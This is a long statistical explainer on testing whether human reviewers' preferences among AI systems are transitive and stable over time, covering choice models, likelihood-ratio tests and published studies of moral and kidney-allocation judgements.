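The last column assumes that the three choice probabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. Three quarters of such draws satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so passing the test with three systems is little evidence for it. With five systems, only 12% of random draws would pass.

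A failure of strong stochastic transitivity may just mean that one system behaves erratically. In an invented example, A scores one point higher than B, and B scores one point higher than C. The random difference between impressions has a standard deviation of 0.5 when reviewers compare A with B, but 2 when they compare either with C, the erratic system. Under the normal model, reviewers pick A over B 98% of the time, B over C 69% and A over C 84%. Strong transitivity fails because 84% is less than 98%, although every system has a fixed score and the ranking is correct.

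The Bradley-Terry product rule can fail even when strong transitivity holds. Suppose reviewers prefer A to B by 16 to 14, B to C by 16 to 14, and A to C by 29 to 1. These counts are close to the 15–15, 15–15 and 29–1 in the misfit example from "Choosing and fitting a choice model with noise". The product rule gives odds of 16/14 × 16/14 = 1.31 that A beats C, or a probability of only 57%. All three versions of stochastic transitivity still hold, because the 97% preference for A over C is larger than the 53% preferences for A over B and B over C. The misfit may arise because reviewers disagree about B. If B refuses nearly everything, half the reviewers might rank it safest and the other half least safe, while almost all of them put A above C. In that case, the misfit is a reason to distrust B's score but isn't evidence that anyone's preferences are circular.

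Sampling error makes it hard to say which conditions a set of systems satisfies. The roundworm study dealt with this by drawing 10,000 sets of values around its estimates and classifying each. In the running example, the same procedure would classify only about three quarters of the draws as strongly transitive, even though the model behind the example is strongly transitive.

### Mixtures of rankings and the triangle inequality

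The stochastic transitivity conditions make sense if each reviewer has one fixed ranking and sometimes departs from it. The random-preference model described earlier, in which the ranking itself varies, implies its own condition on the choice probabilities, the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

If A is above B 90% of the time and B is above C 90% of the time, both are true at least 80% of the time. Whenever both are true, a transitive ranking also puts A above C, so P(A over C) must be at least 80%. The inequality must hold however the three systems are labelled.

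Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the difference with two advisers who choose where to meet their students. In 30 offers of each pair, the first adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She teaches in three different buildings and always picks the place nearest to that day's classroom, so her ranking is transitive each day and looks circular only when the days are combined. The second adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These choices look more sensible, but no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them, because the last figure would have to be at least 80%.

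Probabilities of 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C show the same conflict. They break weak stochastic transitivity because 0.4 is less than one half, but they satisfy the triangle inequality because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. The following mixture produces them:

| Ranking, safest first | How often the reviewer uses it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
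| C, B, A | 20% |

Conversely, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but break the triangle inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is above the limit of 1. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that neither condition implies the other. For three systems, moderate stochastic transitivity guarantees both.

Mixtures of rankings matter most when a study pools its reviewers, because the pooled preferences can form a cycle even if every reviewer is consistent. Suppose Ana ranks three systems A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Carla ranks them C, A, B, and none of them makes an error. Ana and Carla put A above B, Ana and Ben put B above C, and Ben and Carla put C above A. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, and together they form a cycle. Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785.

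If each of the three reviewers judges ten cases, the pooled counts are 20–10 around the loop, and each system wins 30 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then gives all three systems the same score. A developer who saw only the scores would conclude that the panel found the systems equally safe, even though each reviewer had a clear favourite. Checking each reviewer's comparisons separately for loops would show that the pooled loop comes from disagreement between reviewers.

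### Statistical tests

Observed win rates can violate a condition by chance. An order-constrained likelihood-ratio test allows for this by comparing how well the observed win rates fit the counts with how well the best-fitting probabilities that satisfy the condition do. If the observed rates satisfy the condition, the two fits are identical and the test cannot reject it. Otherwise, twice the difference between the log-likelihoods measures how badly the condition fails.

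In an invented example, reviewers pick A over B in 27 of 30 judgements, B over C in 27 of 30, and A over C in 15 of 30. The best-fitting probabilities that satisfy the triangle inequality are 0.815, 0.815 and 0.631, and the test statistic is 5.4. If the true probabilities lay exactly on the boundary, the observed rates would satisfy the inequality half the time, giving a statistic of zero. The p-value is therefore half the value in an ordinary chi-squared table, or about 0.01. The analyst would reject the mixture model if the judgements are independent.

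Testing the wrong condition can be misleading, as the adviser's choices show. Each of her choices followed a transitive ranking, but with counts of 20–10 around the loop, the same kind of test rejects weak stochastic transitivity with a p-value of about 0.03.

For up to five systems, the triangle inequalities, together with the rule that the two probabilities for each pair sum to 1, describe the mixture model completely. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used them in a study with five items and 15 choices per pair, and used the specialised software QTEST when someone's choices broke an inequality. More than five systems require extra inequalities, and their number grows very quickly. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) cites a lower bound of 488,602,996 inequalities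 for eight options and develops a more compact description that makes larger studies feasible. For a safety panel, it is easier to test a few sets of three to five systems.

A Bayes factor can measure support for a condition as well as evidence against it. It divides the probability of the data if the condition holds by their probability if any choice probabilities are possible. If all choice probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor equals the probability that the condition holds after seeing the data, divided by the probability that it held before. Because the first probability cannot exceed 100%, support for a condition is limited, while evidence against it is not. With three systems, weak stochastic transitivity has a 75% probability before any data, so the Bayes factor in its favour cannot exceed 1/0.75 = 1.33, however much data the panel collects. The limit is 4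 for strong transitivity with three systems and about 8.5 for weak transitivity with five.

Win rates leave out which answers occurred together. The true-and-error model introduced earlier uses this information by treating a reviewer's answers to all three pairs as one pattern. There are eight possible patterns, six rankings and two loops. A loop can be a true preference reported without error, or a true ranking with an error in it. For the loop of A over B, B over C and C over A,

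P(loop) = p_loop(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃) + p_ABC(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃ + …,

where each p is the share of occasions on which that pattern is the true one, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the error rates for the three pairs. The remaining terms cover the other six patterns. The analyst fits the model with loops allowed as true preferences, then without them, and checks whether the fit becomes significantly worse.

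Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, gives a hypothetical data set in which this changes the conclusion. A person judges all three pairs in each of 200 rounds, choosing A over B 79.5% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 59.5%. Those rates satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. But in 71 rounds the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in another 11 the reverse, so 41% of rounds are circular, which is more than coin flips would produce.

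A true-and-error model fits almost perfectly (chi-squared 0.10 on three degrees of freedom) if the person truly has the circular preference in 66% of rounds and the ranking A, C, B in the rest. The best model with only transitive preferences fits very badly (chi-squared 32.9 on one degree of freedom). The assumption that answers are independent also fails (chi-squared 26.7 on four degrees of freedom).

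This test generally needs more than one answer per pair. The eight possible answer patterns provide only seven independent frequencies, while the model already needs eight parameters, five for the probabilities of the six rankings and three for the error rates. Reviewers therefore have to judge each pair twice in a session, as they would for estimating error rates.

| Test | Data needed | What rejection means |
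|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fit | Win counts for at least three pairs that form a triangle | One score per system with logistic noise does not fit; preferences may still be transitive |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Many independent judgements of each pair | No single ranking explains the majority choices; the cause may be a mixture of rankings |
| Triangle inequality | Many independent judgements of each pair | No mixture of transitive rankings produces these win rates |
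| True-and-error model without loops | Each reviewer's answers to all three pairs, twice per session | Some true preferences are circular, if errors are independent and preferences stay fixed within a session |

### The dispute over Tversky's experiment

Psychologists have argued over how to interpret these tests since 1969, when Amos Tversky published *Intransitivity of Preferences*. In his main experiment, people chose between five gambles. They saw each of the ten pairs 20 times, mixed with decoys, and could not declare a tie. Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity and concluded that some people's preferences systematically formed loops. He attributed this to a rule called a lexicographic semiorder, in which people compare two options on one feature and consider another only if the options differ little on the first.

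Regenwetter and colleagues rejected that conclusion, because a person whose ranking changes can violate weak stochastic transitivity without having circular preferences. They tested data from Tversky's experiment and more than 20 other studies of people and animals against the triangle inequalities. Violations were about as common as a 5% false-alarm rate would produce, even though some of the studies used options designed to elicit circular preferences. They concluded that preferences are generally transitive.

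Birnbaum agreed that the evidence for loops was "underwhelming" but objected that the triangle inequality could not have detected many of them. He compared two invented people who each judge three pairs 100 times. One follows the rankings ABC, CAB and BCA about equally often. The other never answers transitively, giving one loop 66 times and its reverse 34 times. Their win rates are almost identical, and both satisfy the triangle inequality. Tversky's surviving data contain only win rates, so nobody can tell which of these people his participants resembled.

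Regenwetter and colleagues had also assumed that repeated answers were independent. That assumption is doubtful, though Cha and colleagues defended it in the *Reply* discussed under "Estimating consistency from repeated judgements". Even so, Birnbaum's example of two invented people shows only that the reanalysis could have missed loops, not that it did.

Researchers also still disagree about whether people systematically violate transitivity. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) wrote that there was no consensus that any situation produces systematic violations. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* describes a review of six replications of Tversky's task, in which many individuals predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. Their model explains these violations by how people compare the features of two gambles, but the violations don't by themselves rule out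 that each person had a transitive ranking that changed between choices.

A safety panel can avoid the part of the dispute that comes from missing data. If each reviewer judges all three pairs for a case in the same session, and the study keeps the individual answers, the analyst can see directly whether loops occur and recur. In the misfit example, if half the reviewers rank the systems B, A, C and the other half A, C, B, the win rates are close to 15–15 and 29–1, and there are no loops. If every judgement is instead an independent draw with those same win rates, a quarter of the passes are circular.

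### Two tests of AI judges

Pokharel and colleagues used the coefficient of consistency to assess three small language models, versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen with seven or eight billion parameters. The models judged which of two households was more vulnerable to future homelessness, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. Three data sets covered households and one covered patients, with 325 to 698 cases in each. In each of two independent runs, every model judged a random 40% of the pairs in each data set.

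The researchers also used Kendall's τ to measure how similar the rankings from the two runs were. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for families and emergency patients. The loop rates are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Cases | Model | Coefficient ζ | Sets of three that form loops | τ between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | Llama | 0.867 | 3.4% | 0.880 |
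| Families | DeepSeek | 0.815 | 4.6% | 0.885 |
| Families | Qwen | 0.793 | 5.2% | 0.930 |
| Patients | Llama | 0.900 | 2.5% | 0.895 |
| Patients | DeepSeek | 0.839 | 4.0% | 0.896 |
| Patients | Qwen | 0.819 | 4.5% | 0.897 |

All the loop rates are far below the 25% that guessing would produce. Pokharel and colleagues emphasise that no model was best on both measures, since Llama had the fewest loops and Qwen had the most stable rankings. This contrast is clear for families, but for patients the three models' rankings were almost equally stable, so it would be reasonable to prefer Llama there.

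Their explanation of the loops is less convincing. In a Bradley-Terry simulation with equally spaced items, the loop rate fell as they added items, but in the real data it stayed constant. They took this as evidence that the models' errors do not depend on how far apart the cases are. However, they varied the number of real cases by drawing random subsets of the same data. Every set of three cases is equally likely to appear in such a subset, so the expected loop rate stays about the same whatever causes the loops. In the simulation, adding items also widened the range of scores, which made most sets of three easier to order consistently.

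The simulations are more useful for planning a study. With 30 items and a coefficient of about 0.86, τ between the rankings from two samples rose from 0.55 when each sample contained a fifth of the pairs to 1 when both contained all of them. A panel with few loops but an unstable ranking therefore needs more comparisons. The paper is right that more data cannot raise a low coefficient, but more judgements still improve the ranking if the loops come from noise. At a coefficient of 0.5, the simulated τ was about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100, where each item was in many more comparisons.

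Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested choice probabilities instead of counting loops. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying exam answers, and asked which situation was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven moral principles. Six blocks of descriptions, ordered by severity, and two presentation orders made 12 sets of 21 pairs per model, or 60 sets in all. The researchers took each choice probability from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers "1" and "2", so they didn't need to repeat questions.

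| Model | Sets that fit one ranking in most choices | Sets that fit one ranking at 90% or more on every pair | Sets that fit a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The first column of results is for a test of weak stochastic transitivity. Wasson and colleagues stress that 24 of the 60 sets failed. But with seven options, only 0.24% of all possible patterns of majority choices are transitive, so the 36 passes show a great deal of structure. The tests also made no allowance for the small departures from transitivity that are excused as sampling error in human data, so a loop among three nearly even choices counted as a failure.

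Presentation order is a bigger concern. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In one block, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and as the second least serious in the reversed order.

Averaging each model's probabilities over all 12 sets hid these problems. Four of the five models then satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model, with similar rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged probabilities satisfied the mixture model, although none of its 12 individual sets did. Averaging sets that each fit a mixture of rankings always gives another set that fits one, so averaging can create a fit to the mixture model but never destroy it. It can also create weak stochastic transitivity, or destroy it where every set had it. A safety panel that pools cases before testing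 transitivity could therefore miss loops that occur on every kind of case.

The models answered without reasoning first. The study's lesson about averaging is more likely to apply to human experts than its failure rates are. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's moral judgements did satisfy models of transitive choice.

### What makes preferences truly circular

Real loops can arise when a reviewer considers different risks for different pairs. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* warns that mixing motivations within one preference test can produce them. Tversky's lexicographic semiorder shows how this could happen in a safety review. Suppose a reviewer first compares how well the answers withhold dangerous detail, and compares the quality of their warnings only if the scores for detail differ by less than two points. The scores below are invented,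 and higher means safer.

| System | Withholds dangerous detail | Quality of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 |

A and B differ by only one point on detail, so the reviewer picks A for its better warnings. The reviewer picks B over C for the same reason. But C scores two points higher than A on detail, so the reviewer picks C over A. Each choice is defensible, and the reviewer would make the same three choices again.

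A reviewer who prefers whichever system is better on more criteria can also create a loop, which is the majority cycle with criteria in place of reviewers. Suppose the criteria are cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-harm. If the systems rank A, B, C on cyberattacks, B, C, A on biological weapons, and C, A, B on self-harm, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria.

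A study's design can produce a false loop even if the reviewer's scores are perfectly ordered. Suppose C scores 0.8 above B, B scores 0.8 above A, and the study always shows A before B, B before C, and A before C. With a position effect of 1.2 in favour of whichever system comes first, the logistic model gives choice probabilities of 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 40% for A over C. The same probabilities violated weak stochastic transitivity above, but here the violation is due entirely to position. Position effects could account for some of the failures that Wasson and colleagues found, since they tested each presentation order separately. A safety panel can remove the problem by balancing positions.

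If a loop recurs when the same reviewer judges the same transcripts again with the positions swapped, the developer should ask the reviewer which risk decided each choice. If the reviewer applied different criteria to different pairs, the question was probably too broad. The developer can then ask about each kind of risk separately and publish a ranking for each. To combine these rankings into one, it has to decide how much each risk counts and apply the same weights to every pair.

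## Testing whether preferences stay stable over time

A developer that compares this year's model with last year's needs to know whether its reviewers still judge by the same standard. If a reviewer's answers differ between March and June, ordinary noise may have reversed some close judgements while the underlying scores stayed the same. Or the amount of noise may have changed, perhaps because the reviewer was tired in June. Only a change in the scores themselves would count as a loss of stability.

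### Changed noise and changed scores

Comparisons of a single pair of systems can't show whether the noise or the scores changed. The table gives the choice probabilities in the running example, with two invented possibilities for June.

| Pair | March | June, if the noise doubles | June, if A and B exchange scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 59% | 33% |
| B over C | 67% | 59% | 80% |
| A over C | 80% | 67% | 67% |

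Doubling the noise and exchanging A's and B's scores both lower A's win rate against C from 80% to 67%, but they affect the other two pairs differently. Doubling the noise halves every score gap relative to the noise, so all three probabilities move towards 50% and the ranking stays the same. Exchanging the scores moves the probabilities in different directions and puts B first.

Reviewers' choices can't show whether noise has doubled or score differences have halved. Marketing researchers have argued over the same problem, which *Rejoinder—Temporal Stochastic Inflation in Choice-Based Research* describes as separating "coefficient scale" from "error scale" over time. The distinction doesn't affect the ranking, but it matters if the developer wants to claim that C has nearly caught up with A.

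### Comparing three fits

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for comparing scores from two sets of choices that may differ in noise. The test works as follows for two sessions and n systems.

1. Fit the choice model to each session separately and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit both sessions together with one set of scores, but multiply all of June's gaps by a factor k. This factor is March's noise divided by June's, so k is one half if the noise doubled.
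3. Fit both sessions together again with k fixed at 1.
4. Take twice the difference between the log-likelihoods from steps 1 and 2, and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. A large value means that the scores changed by more than a common factor.
5. If step 4 finds no such change, take twice the difference between steps 2 and 3. This tests for a change in noise, with one degree of freedom.

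The table shows the test results for the March counts from the running example and two invented sets of June counts, which roughly match the two possibilities above.

| June counts for A–B, B–C and A–C | Separate fits | Common scores, free k | Everything common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–12, 18–12, 20–10 | −112.70 | −112.70 | −113.67 |
| 10–20, 24–6, 20–10 | −106.41 | −111.18 | −111.18 |

In the first row, common scores fit as well as separate ones, with k at about 0.53. Step 5 gives a test statistic of 1.9 (p = 0.16), so the test does not detect a near-doubling of the noise. In the second row, step 4 gives a test statistic of 9.5 (p = 0.002), which is strong evidence that the scores changed.

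The analyst should stop after a rejection in step 4, because k has no clear meaning once the scores differ. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports such a rejection. Preferences differed between people in South Africa and Zimbabwe (chi-squared 44.47), so the researchers could not test for a difference in noise and modelled the countries separately.

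Other researchers have used the test to check for changes over time. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* describes applying it to the first, second and last batches of questions in one survey, to look for learning and fatigue. In *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics*, people chose between livestock markets before and after a reminder to pay attention. The test rejected equal preferences only at the 10% level, and the change in noise was not significant.

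Small panels will miss most changes. If A's wins over C fall from 24 to 20 out of 30, the difference is not statistically significant (z ≈ 1.2, p = 0.24). Detecting a true fall from 80% to 67% four times out of five takes about 172 judgements of that pair in each session. Detecting a doubling of noise using all three pairs takes about 106 judgements per pair in each session.

These figures treat the sessions as independent samples. If the same reviewers judge the same transcripts twice, counting how many answers changed in each direction is usually more sensitive. But even if four answers changed from A to C and none from C to A, the exact p-value would be 0.125.

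### When reviewers' noise changes by different amounts

Using a single k assumes that every reviewer's noise changed by the same factor. Suppose 60% of a panel prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A. In March, every reviewer picks the system they prefer 90% of the time, so A wins 58% of the judgements. By June, the reviewers who prefer A have become careless and pick it only 60% of the time, while the others are as careful as before. A now wins 40% of the judgements, so the majority has switched to B even though no reviewer's preference has changed.

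Economists face a version of this problem when they compare two ways of measuring preferences. They can ask people to choose between a certain $14 and a 50% chance of $30, or ask what certain sum would be worth as much to them as the gamble. People tend to choose the certain payment more often than their valuations imply, and many researchers have concluded that people have no stable preferences.

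O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that a difference between people's choices and their valuations doesn't imply unstable preferences if both measurements are noisy. Under their basic assumptions, a person with a stable preference must favour the same option more than half the time in both choices and valuations, but the two probabilities can otherwise differ. In a group of people with different preferences and different noise, the share favouring an option in choices can be far from the share favouring it in valuations. Even under the strictest assumptions about noise and differences between people, half of all possible combinations of the two shares are compatible with stable preferences.

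In a re-examination of 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent papers, only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second fell outside the range compatible with stable preferences by more than chance would explain. But a test that linked each person's choices to that person's own valuations, and assumed normally distributed preferences and noise, rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. The deviations had no consistent direction.

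The richer data made the test far more powerful, so a safety panel should keep each reviewer's answers linked across sessions. But the second result also depends on assuming a normal distribution. As O'Donoghue and colleagues point out, a rejection may mean that one of the added assumptions is wrong, not that preferences are unstable.

### Comparing repeats within and between sessions

Linked answers also allow a check that needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, using the same formula as for swapped repeats. If a reviewer judges a comparison twice in each session, picking A with probability p₁ in March and p₂ in June, the average match rate within sessions exceeds the match rate between them by (p₁ − p₂)², provided the answers are otherwise independent. If noise doubles, A's probability against C falls from 80% to 67%, and the match rates differ by less than 2 percentage points.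 If the reviewer's preference reverses, from 80% to 20%, they differ by 36 points. A match rate between sessions that is clearly lower than the average within them therefore suggests changed preferences much more than changed noise. The check also detects changes that cancel out in the win rates, such as half the panel moving towards A and half towards C.

In an invented example, repeated answers to the same comparison match 82% of the time within each session and 72% of the time between sessions. The difference of 0.10 implies a typical (root-mean-square) change of 32 points in choice probability. If reviewers err on a tenth of their judgements, the same difference would arise if their true preferences completely reversed on about 16% of the comparisons. Birnbaum and Wan's extension of the true-and-error model covers longer series of sessions, in which the true preference can drift from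 one session to the next, so answers match less often the further apart the sessions are.

### Kidney allocation over ten sessions

Some of the most detailed evidence on repeated moral choices comes from lay people. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants recruited online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependents and, in the first study, their past crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks.

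Every session included the same six pairs, shown once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled which side each patient appeared on and the order of the features. They intended three of the pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. They analysed only participants who answered at least half of the 600 questions, which left 19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

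For each pair, they measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient whom that person chose more often.

| Study | Easy pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First, 19 people | about 99% on each | 95.3%, 93.9%, 89.7% |
| Second, 52 people | 99.0%, 99.6%, 99.4% | 85.8%, 86.4%, 87.9% |

In the first study, only the last controversial pair really divided the participants. In the second study, individual participants' stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six.

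The index makes people look more stable than they are, because it cannot fall below 50%. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would average about 62% over ten repeats and about 59% over the second study's 20, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. So a stability of 86% is roughly two thirds of the way from guessing to perfect consistency. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, two of a participant's answers to the same controversial pair would have differed about a fifth of the time.

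Most of this instability looks like noise on close decisions. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. On the controversial pairs in the second study, participants were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (rank correlation 0.54). Answers that went against a participant's usual choice also took longer, averaging 11.4 to 13.7 seconds on the three pairs, compared with 9.1 to 10.0 seconds for usual answers. A model with fixed scores and constant noise would produce both patterns, and neither is evidence that people answered too quickly.

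Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then measured how often two models for the same person predicted the same choice across every possible pair of patients. In the second study, the predictions matched 79.6% of the time on average, compared with a baseline of 88.6% for artificial participants who applied a fixed rule without error. In the first study, the figures were 80.9% and 88.3%. The researchers took the gap as evidence that people changed how they decided between sessions.

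The baseline is too strict to support that conclusion. Real participants make errors, so a model fitted to 60 of their answers will differ between sessions even if their weights never change. A fairer baseline would give the artificial participants fixed weights and realistic noise, which could remove some or all of the gap.

They were also surprised that models of the same person from different sessions agreed only about six percentage points more often than models of different people (79.6% against 73.4% in the second study). But the comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, which should be less noisy, so the gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

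### A larger follow-up

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, repeated the design with more people. It analysed 404 lay participants who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. With six to ten repeats, coin flips would depart from the more common answer only 34% to 38% of the time, so 20% is more than half the rate expected from guessing.

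This study has better evidence of drift. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed less as the time between the sessions grew, which constant noise would not produce. But the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12), and the analysis pooled all participants, so the result may instead reflect that people who took longer breaks were less careful throughout.

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on the stability of their answers and of their session models. The 147 people who were stable on both tended to concentrate on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features, and the weights they gave them appeared to shift. As evidence of this shift, the paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the size of the shift. However, its measure adds up the squared changes from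 each session to the next, so it cannot fall, and random error in the estimated weights would also make it grow.

A prediction test is more convincing. The researchers trained a model on a person's answers from one session and checked how well it predicted that person's later answers. For people who were unstable on both measures, the model's errors increased significantly with the number of questions since training, for three of the four training sessions. Constant noise would have kept the error rate flat, so something about how these people answered must have changed.

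Noise could still explain the result if these participants became more careless over time. Training a model on the fourth session and using it to predict the earlier ones would help to settle this. The model should predict the first session worse than the third if people's weights had drifted, but better if people had only become noisier.

### Retests over weeks and months

The two kidney studies lasted about two weeks at most and involved no medical professionals. No published study appears to have retested AI safety reviewers over months, and retests in other fields have had mixed results.

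In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 American adults the same questions twice, two weeks apart, to measure how consistently people answer, as a benchmark for AI models that imitate them. Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers to a general survey of social attitudes, where random guessing would match 35% of the time. Between the two sessions, their personality scores correlated at 0.95, and their choices in economic games differed by an average of 0.21 on the study's scale.

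The personality scores were probably steadier partly because each one combines several answers, which averages out some noise. A reviewer's score for an AI system, based on dozens of comparisons, should likewise be more stable than any single judgement. Park and colleagues deliberately combined measurement error, uncertainty and real drift into one benchmark, which suits their purpose but doesn't show how much anyone's attitudes changed.

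Consistency can be much lower over three months. In *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain*, agreement between participants' estimated preferences in the two waves had a kappa of only 0.28. The estimated noise fell to about a sixth of its earlier level among white participants and rose about eightfold among African Americans. The paper suggests that experience of treatment made the choices clearer for the first group and harder for the second. Changes this large may also reflect the difficulty of estimating noise.

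*Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* reports that preferences generally differ significantly between test and retest. By contrast, *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* reports high stability in a survey on food technology, but also that people who agreed to a retest had been more consistent in the first survey than those who did not.

The same selection may have made preferences in the kidney studies look more stable than they were, since only 29 of the 82 people in Boerstler's second study answered every question. A safety panel can check for this selection by comparing how consistently reviewers who returned and reviewers who didn't answered repeated questions in the first session.

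### Changes that reviewers have good reason to make

A reviewer may change her mind for a good reason, such as learning that an answer she took for harmless contains a step that works. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes like this from arbitrary ones, such as those due to fatigue, and conclude that researchers usually can't tell the two apart from choices alone. The participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered most to them.

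Developers can plan a study so that the likely causes leave different traces.

| Cause | Where answers should change | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system was updated | Only in comparisons that use its new transcripts | Include the old frozen transcripts in the same session |
| New evidence about a danger | In cases where that danger appears | Ask which fact changed the reviewer's mind |
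| A new threat model | In cases the threat affects, from a known date | Compare them with unaffected cases |
| Discussion among reviewers | In cases they discussed, mostly towards agreement | Collect private answers before and after |
| Drift in standards | Across many cases, often without a stated reason | Compare matches within and between sessions |

System updates are the easiest cause of a change in preference to rule out. If reviewers in June judge A's March transcripts as they did before, but rate the updated version of A lower, the change is in the system rather than the reviewers. Without the old transcripts, the developer could not tell whether the system had become worse or the reviewers had become stricter.

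A threat model is an account of who might attack or misuse a system, and how. Suppose reviewers' threat model changes between sessions because they learn of attacks that hide instructions in web pages. In an invented study with frozen transcripts, A's wins over C fall from 24 to 15 out of 30 on cases that involve browsing, but stay at 24 out of 30 on other cases. A new threat model should produce this pattern, whereas general fatigue would have affected both kinds of case. The evidence would still be modest, because the difference between the two changes has a z value of only about 1.9 if the judgements are independent.

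Discussion can raise agreement because one reviewer points out a dangerous passage that the others missed, or because the others defer to the most senior person in the room. It may be hard to tell which happened from the rise in agreement alone. Collecting private answers before the discussion preserves the reviewers' independent judgements, and their answers afterwards should not count as additional independent evidence.

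Reviewers' reasons can help explain changes in their preferences, provided the study asks for them directly. In *Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection* (Chen and Cummings, 2023), 33 people with machine-learning experience chose the best statistical model in three scenarios and rated the importance of four criteria each time. The researchers classed 13 of them as inconsistent in how they ordered the criteria, and only two of those 13 explained why. The scenarios used different amounts of data, so some of the other 11 may also have had good reasons, but they did not give them when asked in general terms to explain their choice.

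A safety panel should log a short reason with every judgement. Once it has collected all the repeat judgements, it can show reviewers the answers they changed and ask what made the difference. Asking sooner would encourage them to remember and copy their earlier answers. People can invent a reason afterwards, so the developer should check it against the other judgements. For example, if a reviewer says she changed her mind because of hidden instructions in web pages, her changed answers should mainly be on cases that involve browsing.

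The cause also determines which answers to use. If the scores have stayed the same, the analyst can combine the sessions, allowing for any change in noise. If reviewers have adopted a better standard, averaging old and new answers would produce a ranking that reflects neither standard. It is better to use the later judgements and have the panel re-judge the older systems' frozen transcripts, so that every system is judged by the same standard.
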